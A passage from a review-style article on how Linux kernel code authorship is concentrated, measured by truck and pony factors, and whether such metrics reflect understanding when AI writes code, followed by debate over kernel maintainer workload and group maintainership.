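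By version 4.17, 15,873 people had contributed code to the kernel. Only 26% of them counted as an author of at least one file, which is the study's definition of a significant contribution. This share stayed between 25% and 28% for all thirteen years, although the number of authors grew from 443 to 4,048.

Even among these authors, the work was very unevenly distributed. Half had three files or fewer, and about three quarters had ten or fewer. About 80 people, or 2%, had more than 100 files each.

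But authorship became less concentrated over the period. The ten developers with the most files accounted for 43% of the kernel's files in the first release and 14% in the last. Part of that fall is unsurprising, since the number of authors grew from 443 to 4,048. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all authors, fell less, from 0.82 to 0.75. It is 0 when all authors have the same number of files and approaches 1 when one author has nearly all of them. The median for 118 other open-source projects that Avelino and colleagues examined was 0.79, so the kernel is slightly less unequal than a typical project.

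Avelino and colleagues also found that 76% of authors were specialists, with all their files in one of the study's six areas: drivers, architecture-specific code, the core, networking, file systems, and miscellaneous files. Specialists were most common in drivers, where developers can often work without touching the rest of the kernel. In the core, only 17% of authors were specialists.

These areas are much broader than the subsystems in the MAINTAINERS file. Someone who writes both a USB driver and a graphics driver still counts as a specialist, because both fall in the drivers area. Splitting the kernel into its 16 top-level directories gave almost the same result, 74%, but this split also keeps nearly all drivers together. The work is probably divided more finely than either figure suggests.

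The number of specialists suggests that most people can contribute while knowing only part of the kernel, which supports the case for delegation, but it also means that few people may know any given part. About 73% of the files in version 4.17 had only one author, and a quarter of all authors shared no file with anyone else. Among the rest, authors with many co-authors tended to work with authors who had few. Avelino and colleagues suggest that this reflects a kind of mentoring, though experienced developers repairing newcomers' code would produce the same pattern.

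### The pony factor

The pony factor is simpler to calculate because nobody has to decide who counts as an author. It is the smallest number of contributors who together account for at least half of the contributions to a file, folder or project. Daniel Gruno of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, came up with it. If Ana wrote 40 lines of a 100-line file, Ben 35 and Cy 25, the pony factor is 2, because Ana wrote less than half of the file but she and Ben together wrote 75 lines.

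The definition doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, and the choice affects the result. *Contribution-Based Firing of Developers?* (Orrei, Raglianti and colleagues, 2023) tests several measures of contribution on 1,011 GitHub projects with a median of 230 contributors. By number of commits, the median pony factor was 2, and 99.3% of the projects scored below 25. By lines changed across all commits, 99.5% scored below 12.

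Orrei and colleagues also tried to account for forgetting by giving older changes less weight. They used a formula, based on the work of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which the share of a memory that a person retains falls exponentially with time. With this adjustment, 99.3% of the projects had a pony factor below 7. Compared with counting changed lines, the adjustment lowered the pony factor in 44% of projects, left it unchanged in 44% and raised it in 12%.

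The results diverged widely for Prebid.js, an advertising library to which many separate developers have added small adapters. Its pony factor was 82 by commits, 10 by changed lines and 3 after the adjustment for forgetting. Orrei and colleagues warn that no independent list of key developers exists to check any of these figures against. They also found that a project-wide count can miss important people. In the data-analysis project Apache Drill, Laurent Goujon was not among the few who accounted for half of the contributions, but he was clearly a key developer of the parts written in C++.

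The largest count so far, in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026), covers almost 190 million projects. Mockus calculated the smallest number of people who together made at least half of the commits, which he calls the bus factor and which is the pony factor measured by commits. One person had made at least half of the commits in 96.5% of the projects and in 95.1% of their 7.49 billion files.

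A single dominant contributor is very common in both projects and files, but less so than these figures suggest, because 84% of the projects had only one developer, and many of those are presumably personal experiments or coursework. Among the roughly 30 million projects with more than one developer, one person had made at least half of the commits in about 78%. The same was true of about 48% of the files that more than one developer had changed.

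Mockus mainly wanted to work out which names and email addresses belong to the same person. Someone who commits from a work address and a home address looks like two developers, which makes a project seem less dependent on one person than it is. Merging such identities cut the number of projects that appeared to have a bus factor of 2 or more from 18.7 million to 6.7 million. His method still misses some duplicates and sometimes combines different people, but the size of the change is a reason to be careful with older estimates. Avelino and colleagues, for instance, would not have matched two accounts with different email addresses and quite different spellings of a name.

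### Many authors in the kernel, one main author per file

Pilone and colleagues calculated the pony factor for whole projects and for the files and folders inside them. Each of their 80 projects has at least 213,000 lines, and a contribution in their study is a line in the current code. For a file, folder or project f, they define the pony factor as:

PF(f) = min |S| such that C(S, f) ≥ 0.5 × C(D, f)

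Here D is everyone with lines in f, S is a group of people from D, and C is the number of lines a group has in f. The formula gives the smallest group with at least half of the lines.

For whole projects, Linux had the highest pony factor in the sample, at 360, followed by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, at 263. But 42 of the 80 projects scored 3 or less.

Pilone and colleagues found that 87% of files and 82% of folders had a pony factor of 1, meaning that one person wrote at least half of their lines. Only 0.16% of files and 0.78% of folders scored above 5. The 87% figure would probably be higher if the study had included files with only one commit, since each of those has a single author.

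Linux can score 360 even if most of its files score 1, because different files have different main authors. If a program has 1,000 files of equal length, each written by a different person, every file has a pony factor of 1, but the program has a pony factor of 500 because it takes 500 people to account for half of it. If one person had written all 1,000 files, each file would still score 1, and so would the program. A project's score therefore depends on how many files each person writes as well as how many people share each file.

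The pony factor is 1 for 82% of folders, which suggests that one person often writes most of a group of related files. If five people had each written one of five equally long files in a folder, its pony factor would be 3. But half of the folders contain only three items or fewer, and a folder with a single file necessarily has the same score as that file.

The 87% and 82% are totals for all 80 projects, and Linux's shares may differ somewhat. But in every project at least 63% of files had a pony factor of 1, so most kernel files must have one main author. For folders, the lowest share in any project was 49%.

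Linux's pony factor of 360 and its truck factor of 57 measure different things. The pony factor is based on lines of code in 2026, including drivers, while the truck factor is based on files in 2015, excluding drivers. Counting lines also gives a lot of credit to anyone who adds a very long file. In the AMD graphics driver, for example, git blame credits the huge generated files to whoever committed them. Without such files, the pony factor might well be higher.

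One person often wrote most of a single driver or folder in Linux, though no small group wrote most of the whole kernel. If that person left, most of the remaining kernel developers would never have worked on that code.

The text editor Emacs, in development for about forty years, shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. Its overall pony factor is 9, which looks fairly safe, and its core parts have many authors. But in each of three folders, one person wrote at least half of the lines: the folder for the Java port, the one with most of the official documentation, and the one with scripts for building and installing the program.

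### Age and abandoned folders

Folders with many authors tend to be older. Pilone and colleagues measured a folder's age by the oldest line that is still in it:

| Pony factor of the folder | Median age |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years |
| 2 | 5 years |
| 3 to 5 | 6 years |
| 6 or more | 10 years |

A folder can apparently take a decade to move from one main author to many, if it ever does. But age alone is a poor predictor. Across all folders, the correlation between age and pony factor was only about 0.15, and many old folders still have one main author.

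The comparison also covers different folders at a single point in time, so it cannot show that today's new folders will develop as the older ones did. Folders that attract many contributors may be more likely to survive for ten years. Some of the spread in authorship may also come from renames and clean-ups rather than from more people knowing the code.

Similarly, older projects had a smaller share of files with one main author, and projects with more contributors had more files with a pony factor above 5. The second relationship was strong, with a correlation of 0.80, but these files never made up much more than 1% of a project's total. Files and folders near the top of a project's directory tree were also more likely to have many authors than deeper ones, which fits the finding that driver authors specialise more than people who work on the kernel's core.

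The difference was greatest among folders that nobody was changing. One person had written at least half of the lines in 82% of all folders, 93% of those unchanged for a year, and 97% of those unchanged for five years. Of the roughly 3,100 folders with a pony factor above 5, only 27 (about 0.9%) had gone a year without a change.

Pilone and colleagues call these unchanged folders abandoned and conclude that code with one main author is at greater risk when developers leave. They may be right, but other explanations would produce similar figures. A folder that changes often has more chances to gain authors, so activity can raise the pony factor as well as result from it. Some of the unchanged code may also be finished, as an old driver can be, in which case its author's absence matters only when a change elsewhere breaks the code.

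## Whether records of who wrote the code show who understands it

A driver with one main author looks risky because that author seems to be the only person who understands it. This judgement assumes that someone who has worked on a piece of code understands it, which Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, calls the authorship inference. Every truck factor relies on this assumption. It is reasonable because a person who writes a substantial piece of code usually has to work out what it should do and why.

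A truck factor is also based on the assumption that people who have not written the code could not take it over. The estimate can therefore be wrong because the authors know less than their record would indicate or because other people know more.

### Asking developers whether the estimates are right

In the summer of 2015, Avelino and colleagues posted questions about their results on the public issue trackers of 114 projects they had studied. They asked whether the people the algorithm had removed were the main developers, and whether the project would be in trouble without them. They received answers from 67 projects and kept the 62 in which at least one of the project's ten most active contributors had replied.

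| Answer | They are the main developers | The project would be in trouble without them |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 31 | 24 |
| Partly agree | 18 | 6 |
| Disagree | 9 | 27 |
| Unclear | 4 | 5 |

When unclear answers are excluded, developers at least partly agreed with the list of main developers in 84% of projects, but with the truck factor in only 53%.

Most of those who rejected the list thought it was out of date. In six of the nine projects, they said other people were now in charge. This fits the degree-of-authorship measure, which gives heavy weight to creating a file. A developer of the programming language Clojure said that even the original author has to approach old enough code with "essentially fresh eyes".

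In 21 of the 27 projects whose developers rejected the truck factor, they said that someone else could take over. Two projects had already lost the only person in their truck factor and carried on. But PocketHub, an Android app for GitHub, had almost come to a halt after GitHub stopped maintaining it. Most of the other developers were only predicting how their project would cope with such a loss, and they may have been too optimistic about finding volunteers.

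*A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) tested three methods against developers' answers from 35 projects. Avelino and colleagues' algorithm gave the right truck factor for 71% of the projects. A method that divides knowledge of a file according to each person's share of its commits was right for 69%. The third method, based on git blame, was right for only 34%, largely because it tries random groups of developers and often misses the group that matters, so its result is weak evidence about git blame itself.

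Avelino and colleagues' algorithm matched the developers' answer for all 20 projects whose developers gave a truck factor of 1, but for only about 30% of the 13 projects whose developers gave one between 2 and 5. The overall figure of 71% is probably too favourable, because for 20 of the 35 projects the developers' answer came from the earlier survey, where they had simply agreed with the algorithm's estimate. Ferreira and colleagues discarded 40 other answers from that survey because they gave no usable number, and these presumably included many from developers who had rejected the estimate without offering another.

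Some people matter to a project for reasons that commits don't record. The developers of Symfony, a framework for building websites, named 15 people in their truck factor, and one of them ranked only 22nd by number of commits. Ferreira and colleagues found that he mattered to the project because he got the community to discuss proposed changes. His case also shows a limit of both surveys, which covered who was important to a project rather than who understands its code.

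### Asking developers how well they know their code

In *Degree-of-Knowledge*, Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009) came closer to measuring understanding. For each of seven professional Java programmers, they chose up to 40 pieces of code, such as classes and methods, that the programmer had recently written, changed or looked at. The programmers rated how well they knew each piece. A 5 meant they could reproduce it without looking, a 3 meant they would have to investigate first, and a 1 meant they knew nothing about it. Fritz and colleagues then looked for the formula that best predicted the 246 ratings from the programmers' recorded activity.

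They called the result the degree of knowledge (DOK). It adds one term to the degree of authorship (DOA):

DOK = DOA + 0.190 × ln(1 + DOI)

The degree of interest (DOI) rises when a programmer selects or edits the code and falls as the programmer works on other things. Calculating it requires software that monitors programmers while they work. Avelino and colleagues left this term out, so their truck factors use only the authorship part.

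Even the full formula explained a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Its typical error was 1.17 points on a five-point scale, enough to confuse a programmer who could reproduce the code with one who would have to study it again. The truck-factor method's minimum score for an author, 3.293, is close to the rating for someone who would have to investigate first. An "author" in these studies may therefore need to study a file before they can explain it.

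Fritz and colleagues also asked six members of the team who knew each of 78 packages (groups of related classes) best. When they named one person, that person had the highest score under the degree-of-knowledge formula 55% of the time. The programmers admitted that they were sometimes guessing, so the formula may have been more accurate than this figure. For 21 packages, different people ranked highest under the formula and under a simple count of authorship. For these, the formula matched about half of the team's answers, and the count matched about a quarter.

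The formula probably did better because programmers spend much of their time working with code they did not write. On an average day, each member of this team worked with about 43 pieces of code but had written or changed only 11 of them in the previous three months. A metric based on authorship alone would not capture whatever they had learned about the other 32.

### Forgetting

An author's knowledge also fades, which the degree of authorship ignores. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers to choose a file they had worked on and, without opening it, to rate how familiar they still were with it. Among the 27 who had committed changes to the file on only one day, familiarity roughly followed Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve:

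R = e^(−t/65)

R is the share of familiarity that remains t days after the last commit. On this curve, half is gone after about 45 days and 6% is left after six months.

Developers who returned to a file remembered it much better. Their self-reported familiarity with a file correlated at 0.67 with the number of days on which they had committed changes to it, and at 0.55 with their share of its current lines in git blame. The second correlation supports the many studies that count lines. Familiarity had almost no correlation with how closely developers said they followed others' changes. Krüger and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have counted reading notifications as following the changes.

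These results support metrics that give more weight to recent and repeated work. But Krüger and colleagues, like Fritz and colleagues, relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, so a developer who confidently misremembers a file would count as familiar with it.

### Reviews and meetings

People also learn about code by reviewing it and talking to colleagues. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) describes a bus factor algorithm that Elgun Jabrayilzade and colleagues developed at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. The algorithm uses data on code reviews and meetings as well as commits, taken from the company's own project-management system, which is connected to staff calendars. The researchers ran their algorithm and the one by Avelino and colleagues on JetBrains projects and compared the results with estimates from a survey.

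Few open-source projects could supply such data about meetings, but many keep public records of code reviews. Pilone (2026), in *The Dynamics of Knowledge Concentration in Long-lived Collaborative Software Codebases*, notes that most metrics still ignore reviewing, although the few studies that included it had positive results. He is planning a measure for Linux that combines authorship with reviewing, and has helped to collect more than 20 million emails from the kernel's mailing lists for it, including their Reviewed-by and Acked-by lines. He intends to adjust the measure through interviews with maintainers and then compare it with existing measures.

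Such a measure could credit maintainers like Greg Kroah-Hartman, who are responsible for many files they did not write. But like Kicinski's review score, it might count a quick approval as much as a careful review.

### One developer under several names

All these metrics depend on identifying which commits belong to the same person. Suppose Jane makes 40 of a project's 100 commits from her work address and 30 from her home address. No single address accounts for half of the commits, so the project appears to have a bus factor of at least 2. It is actually 1, because Jane made 70 of the commits.

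Before Mockus merged duplicate identities, 6.7 million projects appeared to have a bus factor of 2 or more. After the merge, nearly two thirds of them turned out to depend on one person. Similarly, 1.12 billion files appeared to have more than one author, but 37% of these had only one after the merge. In 28% of the cases where a file seemed to pass from one developer to another, the same person had used a different name or address.

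Merging identities too freely causes the opposite error. Many unrelated people commit under placeholders such as "Your Name", and an earlier map of the same collection joined about three million identities into a single "person". A project whose contributors were in that group would appear to depend on one developer even if it had dozens.

Mockus therefore checked his map for both errors against pairs of identities that people had judged by hand. The map found 70% of the true matches, and 88% of the matches it made were correct. Because it misses the other 30%, he considers his correction conservative, and the true number of projects with a bus factor of 2 or more may be even lower.

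Better matching of commits to people can establish who made a commit, but not what that person understood. Some of the busiest accounts belong to programs. One program that updates projects' dependencies has made 114.7 million commits, and researchers can exclude it because it commits under its own name. But when a developer commits code that an AI system wrote, the record may show only the developer.

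### Truck factors when AI writes part of the code

*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* estimates how much AI-generated code could change truck factors. Otávio Cury and Guilherme Avelino searched GitHub for source files containing links to ChatGPT conversations, which developers sometimes leave in a comment to show where code came from. They found 2,094 files with working links to conversations that contained code, then looked for lines that appeared both in the conversation and in the commit that added the link. Where they found such lines, developers had copied an average of 39% of the code (median 31%).

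Most of these files belonged to tiny projects, so Cury and Avelino ran a simulation on 24 popular ones, including Linux. They randomly chose between 10% and 50% of each developer's files and removed 39% of the lines the developer had added to them, as if an AI had written those lines. They recalculated the truck factor using a newer measure of a developer's expertise in a file, based on how many lines they added, whether they created the file, how long it is and how long ago they last changed it.

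The truck factor fell in 86 of 120 calculations, by a median of two developers, and rose in one. For Linux it fell about 7%, from 604 to 564, when the simulation affected half of each developer's files. Avelino and colleagues reported a truck factor of 57 for Linux in 2016, so the choice of measure and of files can change the result far more than this amount of AI-written code.

The simulation assumes, without testing it, that developers learn less from code they copy, and shows how truck factors would change if that were true. The 39% also comes from people who pasted code from a chat window in 2024 or earlier and openly said so. Agents can now write whole modules, so the person who commits the code types much less of it and may learn much less from it.

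### Wheeler's argument that the metrics are now invalid

Wheeler thinks subtracting some lines cannot solve the problem. He accepts that authorship was a workable guide to who understood the code when people wrote it themselves. He borrows the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programming is building a theory of how a program works, why it has its present form and how it can change. Writing code usually forced people to build such a theory, even if they later forgot it, so authorship and understanding tended to go together.

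Wheeler argues that this connection no longer holds when an agent writes a module and a person merges it. That person may have studied every line, skimmed the module or approved it unread, and the commit looks the same in all three cases. Wheeler concludes that AI-written code invalidates all metrics that infer understanding from authorship, including the truck factor, the degree of authorship and the degree of knowledge. A truck factor for such a project would still show who committed the code.

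He also rejects the obvious fix of giving commits more weight if someone reviewed them thoroughly and less if an agent wrote them. He argues that a person with any given score could still understand the code fully or not at all. Researchers would have to measure understanding directly, for example by asking people to predict how a system will behave or to explain why it has a certain design.

Wheeler's paper contains no new data. He supports his argument with other people's results, such as a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers were about 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. He acknowledges that none of these results directly measures the connection between authorship and understanding. The METR trial does give a reason to distrust developers' self-assessments, and much of the older evidence for authorship metrics also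 depends on those.

He expects that among systems with a lot of AI-written code, the truck factor will stop predicting how well teams deal with unfamiliar failures, while a good measure of understanding would predict it. A team with a high truck factor but little understanding would take longer to fix such a failure, and its first fix would be more likely to fail. His argument fails if truck factors still predict these outcomes as well as they did before AI tools became common. But he offers no evidence of how well they predicted them then, and no one has yet built the measure of understanding that the full comparison needs.

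Defenders of the metrics can reply that reviewing code also builds knowledge of it. Wheeler himself accepts that someone who thoroughly reviews an AI-written module may understand it completely. If developers who spend longer on a review usually understand the code better, review data will give some indication of who understands it.

They can also object that Wheeler holds metrics to too high a standard when he argues against reweighting. Authorship scores have never guaranteed that a person understood the code, but they are useful if people with higher scores tend to understand more, and Wheeler has not shown that this tendency has disappeared. His argument is strongest against metrics that use only commits. The time someone spends reading or editing code is separate evidence, and adding such evidence helped Fritz and colleagues identify the right experts.

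### Experiments on understanding AI-written code

Two experiments from 2026 tested how well people understood programs they had just produced with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

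The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without being able to see it. Some questions asked which of two equivalent snippets they had used, and others what would happen if a certain line changed. Students who had used the agent had built more accurate websites in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers usually consider large.

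All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had also started with better websites. After adjusting for this, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. A commit history would probably have listed each student in both groups as the author of their whole website, and so would not have shown the large difference in understanding between the groups.

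*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller difference. Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chat, then looked for errors that the experimenter had planted in both. On average, they finished searching the code they had written alone 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in it. Participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

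Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students who pasted in the task description as a prompt or automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less. Earlier experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarise had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help did worse on a later quiz, while Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference. Qiao and colleagues studied 15 people and found that an AI assistant did not improve understanding of an existing program, but participants who often checked the assistant's work understood the program much better.

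Together these experiments support Wheeler's claim that the name on a commit is weaker evidence of understanding when AI wrote the code. They also support his critics, because people's understanding depended on how they worked, and a metric could include records of that. But the tasks were small, and people took the tests soon afterwards. None of the experiments involved a developer who had maintained AI-written code for a year, and none compared test results with degree-of-authorship scores or truck factors.

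### Testing authorship scores against understanding

Researchers have rarely compared authorship records with tests of understanding, even for code that people wrote themselves. Oertel and colleagues looked through a review of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that tested participants on their own code. There is therefore little evidence of how well authorship metrics reflected understanding before AI tools, which makes it hard to judge how much worse they have become.

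A study could settle much of this by testing people on files from a large project such as Linux. For each file, researchers would recruit the author with the highest authorship score, the maintainer, someone who had often reviewed patches to the file, and a developer who had never worked on it. Each person would predict what the code does with an unusual input, find a planted error, show where a certain change should go and explain a design decision. The researchers would compare the results with each person's authorship score, reviews and time since last working on the file.

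The sample would need files that people wrote and files that AI wrote. If authorship predicted the results equally well for both, Wheeler would be wrong. If authorship failed to predict the results only for the AI-written files, but reviews still predicted them, the metrics would need different data, as their defenders suggest. If no record of people's work predicted the results for the AI-written files, projects would have to test understanding directly. Wheeler warns that people could learn to pass such tests without understanding the code, so researchers would also need to check whether those who scored well were better at fixing real failures.

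## Whether the maintainer hierarchy keeps up with the kernel's growth

Maintainers can learn about the code by reviewing patches only if they have time to read them properly. The case for delegation also depends on their having that time, because the first maintainer to handle a patch is often the last person to read it closely. Kernel developers have long worried about a shortage of reviewers. Slides from 2017 on the Linux Plumbers Conference website quote Greg Kroah-Hartman's complaint in 2006 that only "a very small group of people" reviewed the kernel's code. They also include Michal Hocko's 2017 warning that patches to the memory-management code were increasing faster than reviewers.

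The kernel grew a great deal in those eleven years despite the shortage, but the shortage may have made patches wait longer or let more errors through.

### Vetter's criticism of single maintainers

Daniel Vetter, who helped to maintain the driver for Intel's graphics chips, thinks the problem is how the kernel organises its maintainers. In *Maintainers Don't Scale* (2017), he argues that the kernel's hierarchy handles each patch inefficiently, especially patches from people who aren't maintainers, which make up about 80% of the total. He accepts that a hierarchy can grow very large, as the administration of a country does.

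In Vetter's account, people mostly become maintainers by accident. Someone writes a piece of code, others start to use it, and the author becomes its maintainer, often for life. When more patches arrive than that person can handle, a frustrated contributor takes over a small part of the code and starts a separate tree for it. As this repeats, the kernel ends up with many of what he calls "boutique trees", each with one busy maintainer.

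A simple graphics driver could need preparatory patches in five of these trees before it could be merged. If each of the five maintainers were unavailable 10% of the time, at least one would be unavailable about 41% of the time. Many maintainers of quiet trees collected patches only once per release, so an absence at that point could delay a patch by three months. A high truck factor does not prevent such delays, because one maintainer's absence is enough to cause them.

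Vetter also accused maintainers of not following their own rules on review. Git records who wrote a commit and who applied it. In *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics*, Vetter treats a commit as a maintainer's own work if the two names match, and as a contributor's if they differ. He then counts how many of the maintainers' own patches had no Reviewed-by or Acked-by line.

| Part of the kernel | Maintainers' own patches with no recorded review |
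|---|---|
| Intel graphics driver | Under 3% |
| Core graphics code | 5% |
| All graphics code | About 25% |
| Directories for the kernel's core and memory management | About 70% |
| Everything outside graphics | About 75% |

Maintainers write about a fifth of all patches. If three quarters of those have no recorded review, roughly 15% of the patches outside graphics enter the kernel on one person's judgement. The true share may be lower, since a colleague can review a patch without being recorded in the commit. Vetter is concerned partly about how many people understand the code. He says that one person may understand a piece of code at first, and that at least two should after a good review. If a maintainer applies their own patch without review, they may remain the only person who understands it.

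Other developers disputed Vetter's use of these figures. In *community management/subsystem governance*, an email discussion among maintainers, Belloni (2018) pointed out that most graphics drivers also come from their own maintainer or from someone the chip's manufacturer pays. He saw "mostly unreviewed maintainer self commits" in graphics, which Vetter criticised in other parts of the kernel, and he suspected that reviews of the big drivers came mainly from insiders. A colleague's review can still spread knowledge of the code, but the author and the reviewer may both leave if the company drops the product.

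In 2018 Vetter reported that maintainers' own patches were a shrinking share of the total, and he took this as a sign that maintainers were overloaded. In an LWN comment posted as blackwood, Vetter (2018) wrote that he had expected the share to stay about the same, and that by his best available measure maintainers were not keeping up with the kernel's growth. He predicted that if the trend continued, many of them would do nothing by about 2025 except hold up other people's work. Kernel developer Paolo Bonzini (2018) objected, in a comment on *Vetter: Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics*, that maintainers do not have to write patches and that working for others can be just as rewarding. In his view, a maintainer who writes less code may simply be doing a different job.

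Kernel development did not stall in 2025. By 13 February 2026, Torvalds had accepted 7,695 commits for the next version, according to *The first half of the 7.0 merge window* (Alden, 2026). Later releases that year were even larger. But these totals include only accepted patches, so they would look much the same if contributors were waiting twice as long or if some had given up.

### How Zhou and colleagues measured the load

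Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work*, tested whether each maintainer's workload was growing. After interviewing four maintainers and reading what others had written about the job, they chose three measures of workload: the number of files a maintainer looks after, the number of commits to those files, and the number of people who wrote those commits. More contributors mean more work because the maintainer has to get used to how each one works.

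The researchers reconstructed the list of maintainers for every file in every month from April 2009 to January 2017. More than three quarters of the files had several maintainers, so they divided the work on each file equally among them. Suppose a maintainer shares one file with one other person and a second file with two others. In one month, one author changes the first file twice, and six authors change the second file once each. Her load for the month is:

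- 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a file
- 2/2 + 6/3 = 3 commits
- 1/2 + 6/3 = 2.5 authors

By all three measures, the average load fell slightly over the period. In drivers, the number of authors per year doubled from about 1,500 to 3,000, but the number of maintainers grew about as fast. In sound, the number of maintainers rose from 19 to 58. Commits per maintainer fell from about ten a month to about four, both in sound and in the code for particular processors.

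But the averages hide large differences between maintainers:

| Part of the kernel | Files per maintainer, mean | Files, median | Commits a month, mean | Commits, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 25.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Processor architectures | 80.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| File systems | 21 | 10 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Networking | 20.1 | 7 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Sound | 47 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Core | 2.8 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
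| Memory management | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The typical sound maintainer looked after the equivalent of one file and dealt with about one commit every three months. The mean was far higher because Jaroslav Kysela and Takashi Iwai maintained the whole subsystem. In drivers, about 10% of the maintainers did 80% of the work. In most other areas, 20% to 40% of the maintainers did that share, and in memory management about 80% did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a flat average can therefore hide a growing load on a few people.

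They also examined whether extra maintainers let a subsystem handle more work. They compared maintainers who had few co-maintainers with those who had many, allowing for differences between individuals and between parts of the kernel. If n is the average number of maintainers per file, they found approximately:

output per maintainer ∝ n^(−1/2)

total output ∝ n × n^(−1/2) = √n

Two maintainers therefore handle about 1.4 times as much as one, and it takes four to double one maintainer's output. The square root approximates three results. The exponents for output per maintainer were −0.41 for files, −0.54 for commits and −0.59 for authors. With these exponents, doubling the output would take about 3.2 maintainers for files, 4.5 for commits and 5.4 for authors.

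The result describes how work and maintainers were spread over the kernel. It cannot show how much more a subsystem could handle with another maintainer, so it doesn't rule out relieving overloaded maintainers by adding more. "Output" here is the number of commits that arrive in the files, which depends mainly on how many patches people send. If a quiet driver gains a second maintainer, nobody writes more patches for it, so each maintainer's share halves even if both could handle ten times as many. The result also doesn't capture the benefit of having a co-maintainer there when the other is away, which is what Vetter's contributors needed.

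### What the workload figures leave out

Dividing the work equally assumes that everyone in the MAINTAINERS file is doing some of it. In another comment on LWN, Vetter warned against counting entries, because many people submit one driver, add themselves as its maintainer and disappear. If one of a file's two maintainers has disappeared, the other has twice the calculated load. If inactive names built up between 2009 and 2017, the average could have fallen while active maintainers were getting busier.

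Zhou and colleagues counted only patches that reached the mainline, so a patch that went through six versions counts once and a rejected patch does not count. One of the maintainers they interviewed said that rejecting code is easier than accepting it and maintaining it for twenty years. Zhou and colleagues concluded that accepted commits could represent most of a maintainer's effort. That argument was reasonable when a plausible patch took some effort to write. It is weaker if people can produce such patches in minutes with AI, since a maintainer may have to read each one carefully to find out that it is wrong.

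The study gives some idea of how often maintainers have to deal with unfamiliar people. In memory management and the core, a maintainer encountered about seven times as many authors over a year as in a typical month, compared with four times as many in drivers. The core maintainers had fewer commits, but their contributors changed more often, and the code is harder. Commit counts don't distinguish between fixing spelling in an experimental driver and working on memory management, which one interviewee said take vastly different levels of skill.

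Zhou et al. and Vetter could therefore both be right. Vetter is mainly concerned with how long contributors wait and whether anyone checks the maintainers, and Zhou et al. measured neither.

### Giving more people the right to apply patches

Vetter's remedy was to stop making every patch pass through a maintainer. Some subsystems already had group maintainership, in which several maintainers share one tree and any of them can apply patches to it. In 2017 he knew of only three: graphics, a group responsible for Intel-compatible processors and parts of the core, and a group that collects code for Arm chips. Torvalds said in 2015 that he had come to like the arrangement, but many developers were sceptical.

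The Intel graphics driver went further by letting its regular contributors apply patches themselves from about the end of 2015. Vetter's abstract for his 2017 talk calls this an experiment that he had expected, at worst, to abandon quietly. It began with two maintainers and about 15 of these "committers", and by early 2017 there were 19 committers. In the first year, authors applied 70% of the driver's patches themselves. They still needed someone else to review their patches, and the figure of under 3% without a recorded review suggests that they nearly always complied.

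The change also affected how people settled disagreements. Previously, a contributor who could not convince a reviewer would ask a maintainer to decide or to merge the patch. Once either the contributor or the reviewer could apply it, they had to reach agreement themselves. The maintainers still coordinated with other trees and sent pull requests. Vetter (2016), in slides also titled *Maintainers Don't Scale*, reported happy contributors, better collaboration and "suddenly a bored maintainer".

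Vetter was judging his own experiment, and Belloni doubted that it was such a success. As Belloni described it, a maintainer who could not keep up had created smaller subsystems beneath his own. Belloni thought this worked because the people in charge of those subsystems were paid to stay. Volunteers maintaining a driver for an old sound card would not have that incentive.

Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald were more favourable in *Scaling Open Source Communities* (2020). They attribute the model's success to thorough testing before a patch goes in, strict review, and tools that simplify the work and reduce errors. They also used records of who works with whom to identify possible committers in other subsystems, and emailed the maintainers there to check the suggestions. Intel would find their conditions for success easier to meet than a small subsystem would, since a chip manufacturer can pay for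 machines that test every patch.

The graphics subsystem's size also causes problems outside it. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reports that Mark Brown raised one at the December 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel maintainers. He complained that graphics developers often copy a commit from one branch to another. The copy gets a new commit ID, so linux-next testers have trouble following it into the mainline. Dave Airlie, a graphics maintainer, replied that his subsystem was too big to work any other way, and that other subsystems had the same problems but were not yet big enough for them to show.

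The Intel model also spreads knowledge of the code, an advantage that the workload figures don't measure. Contributors review each other's patches, so the people already changing the driver learn about them. If maintainers reviewed everything, that knowledge would be concentrated in one or two overloaded people. The benefit depends on how carefully contributors read the patches.

### Who answers for AI-assisted patches

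Zhou and colleagues found that the load on each maintainer stayed flat because the number of maintainers grew along with the number of contributors. AI may break that pattern. Between Linux 6.19 in February 2026 and Linux 7.3 in October, the number of changes per release rose by 31% and the number of developers by 41%, and it takes longer than those eight months to become a trusted maintainer.

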